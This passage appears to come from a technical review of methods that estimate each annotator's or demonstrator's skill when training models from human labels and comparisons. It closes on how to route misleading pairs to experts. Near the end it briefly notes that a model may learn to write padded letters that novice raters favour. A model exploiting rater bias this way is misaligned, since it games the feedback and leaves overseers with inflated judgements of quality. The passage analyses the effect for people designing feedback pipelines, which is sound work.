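The method helped most when both operators belonged to the same skill group. The gain was only three or four points when two of the groups contributed, and there was none when all six people did. If the method worked mainly by discounting novices, it should have helped most with all six. It may instead be correcting for differences in style, or for variation within a group that the labels don't capture. Each result is the average of only three runs.

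It did rank people correctly in a larger test. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave the method the players' endgames but not their ratings. Its estimates of skill rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

It can also combine people with different strengths. In a simulation with three tasks, each demonstrator had mastered one and behaved randomly 90% of the time in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.58, while the learned policy scored 0.80. When all three had mastered every task, the learned policy scored slightly lower than they did (0.89 compared with 0.94), so estimating skill slightly reduces performance when demonstrators are equally skilled.

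The method has no right answers to check against, so it treats whatever fits one consistent policy as skill. If most operators reach for the nut from the same awkward angle, the method will learn that angle and may mark down the one operator who reaches for it properly. MIND MELD avoids this problem only because it starts from known right answers.

### Separating reliable and unreliable labels

Ghiasvand and colleagues apply the same mixture to language models that learn to choose from a fixed list of answers. The system learns a skill value for each annotator while it trains the language model, and needs to know only who gave each answer. They tested it on real crowd labels and scored it against standard answers. The table shows the accuracy of a medium-sized model given all the labels.

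| Labels | Every label counts equally | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's method | Learned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

For toxic comments, a majority vote did worse than no vote. Bad annotators can outvote better ones, and the model is then never trained on the minority's better answer. Learning each annotator's skill made no difference for emotions, where all the annotators had training and were about equally good.

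The first three rows exaggerate what a designer could expect, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built those groups from only the workers who agreed most and least with the standard answers. Some workers agreed with the standard on as few as 9% of the personal-attack labels. Such a worker's answers would be very useful if reversed, but the method can only treat them as guesses.

An experiment with simulated annotators suggests how the method determines whose labels to rely on. Each question had two possible answers. One annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. When every label counted equally, the largest model learned the majority's wrong answers and scored 26%, while the model that learned skill values scored 76%.

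The labels can't explain this success, because a model that matched the two bad annotators would fit more of the data than one that matched the good annotator. The language model probably already favoured the right answers before this training, which would have led it to match the good annotator instead. If so, the method may fail on questions where the model has no prior knowledge, which is where a designer most needs to recognise the expert.

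It also recovers skill less accurately when there are only two options. In the same experiment, it estimated the good annotator's skill at just 0.28. Comparisons always have two options, so this matters for anyone who wants to rank annotators by their choices.

Unlike *REALM*, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) trains on comparisons. It estimates the true preference in each pair and the reliability of each annotator, then gives more reliable annotators' answers more influence on the model. It works best when the data identify who gave each answer. HelpSteer2, one of its two datasets, lacks this information, so the researchers used each answer's position in the list instead, which they acknowledge may add noise. A designer can avoid this problem by recording each annotator's identity, which takes almost no effort.

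Even with those records, a single reliability score leaves out much of what Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to capture. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that such a score is the same in every context, so a pharmacist gets the same weight for medicines and for exercise plans. The deeper problem, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), is that many comparisons of chatbot answers have no true label. Someone who often disagrees with the majority may be careless or may want something different from a chatbot, and an algorithm given only the choices can easily mistake one for the other.

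### Finding the pairs that need an expert

A designer can measure a novice's accuracy, which agreement can't do, by testing the novice on pairs that experts have labelled, and the test doesn't need many pairs. If a novice's true accuracy is 65%, a test of 20 pairs measures it to within about 21 percentage points, and a test of 100 pairs to within about 9. The same pairs can test every novice, so the designer pays the experts to label them only once.

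The test should show which pairs most people get wrong together, as well as each person's score. If eleven novices at 65% make independent errors, nine or more of them will be wrong together on only about one pair in 500. With the misleading cue, this happens on about 12 pairs in 100. A designer who finds a dozen such pairs knows that hiring more novices won't help, and can read the pairs to find out what went wrong. The known pairs have to include subtle cases, because the cue may never appear if the experts choose only pairs with an obvious answer.

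The designer can then send the affected pairs to an expert. If eleven novices judge the four-fifths of pairs without the cue and one expert judges the rest, overall accuracy is 95%, higher than the novices or the expert would achieve alone. Using novices still saves money if each of their judgements costs less than an eleventh of the expert's, because eleven novice judgements replace one expert judgement.

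Sending the expert only the pairs on which novices disagree would not achieve this. In the example, novices agree slightly more on the misleading pairs than on the others. They split about 80 to 20 in favour of the wrong letter when the cue is present, and about 76 to 24 in favour of the right one when it isn't.

Length would be a better guide if the novices err by preferring padded letters. The designer could send the expert every pair in which one letter is much longer. Even if that were 40% of all pairs, twice as many as necessary, accuracy would still be 92%.

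The proportion of misleading pairs may also rise during training, as the model learns to write the padded letters that novices choose. If the cue came to affect two-fifths of the pairs instead of one-fifth, a vote by novices could be right on at most 60% of pairs, however many of them voted. The designer therefore has to repeat the test with the model's latest drafts.
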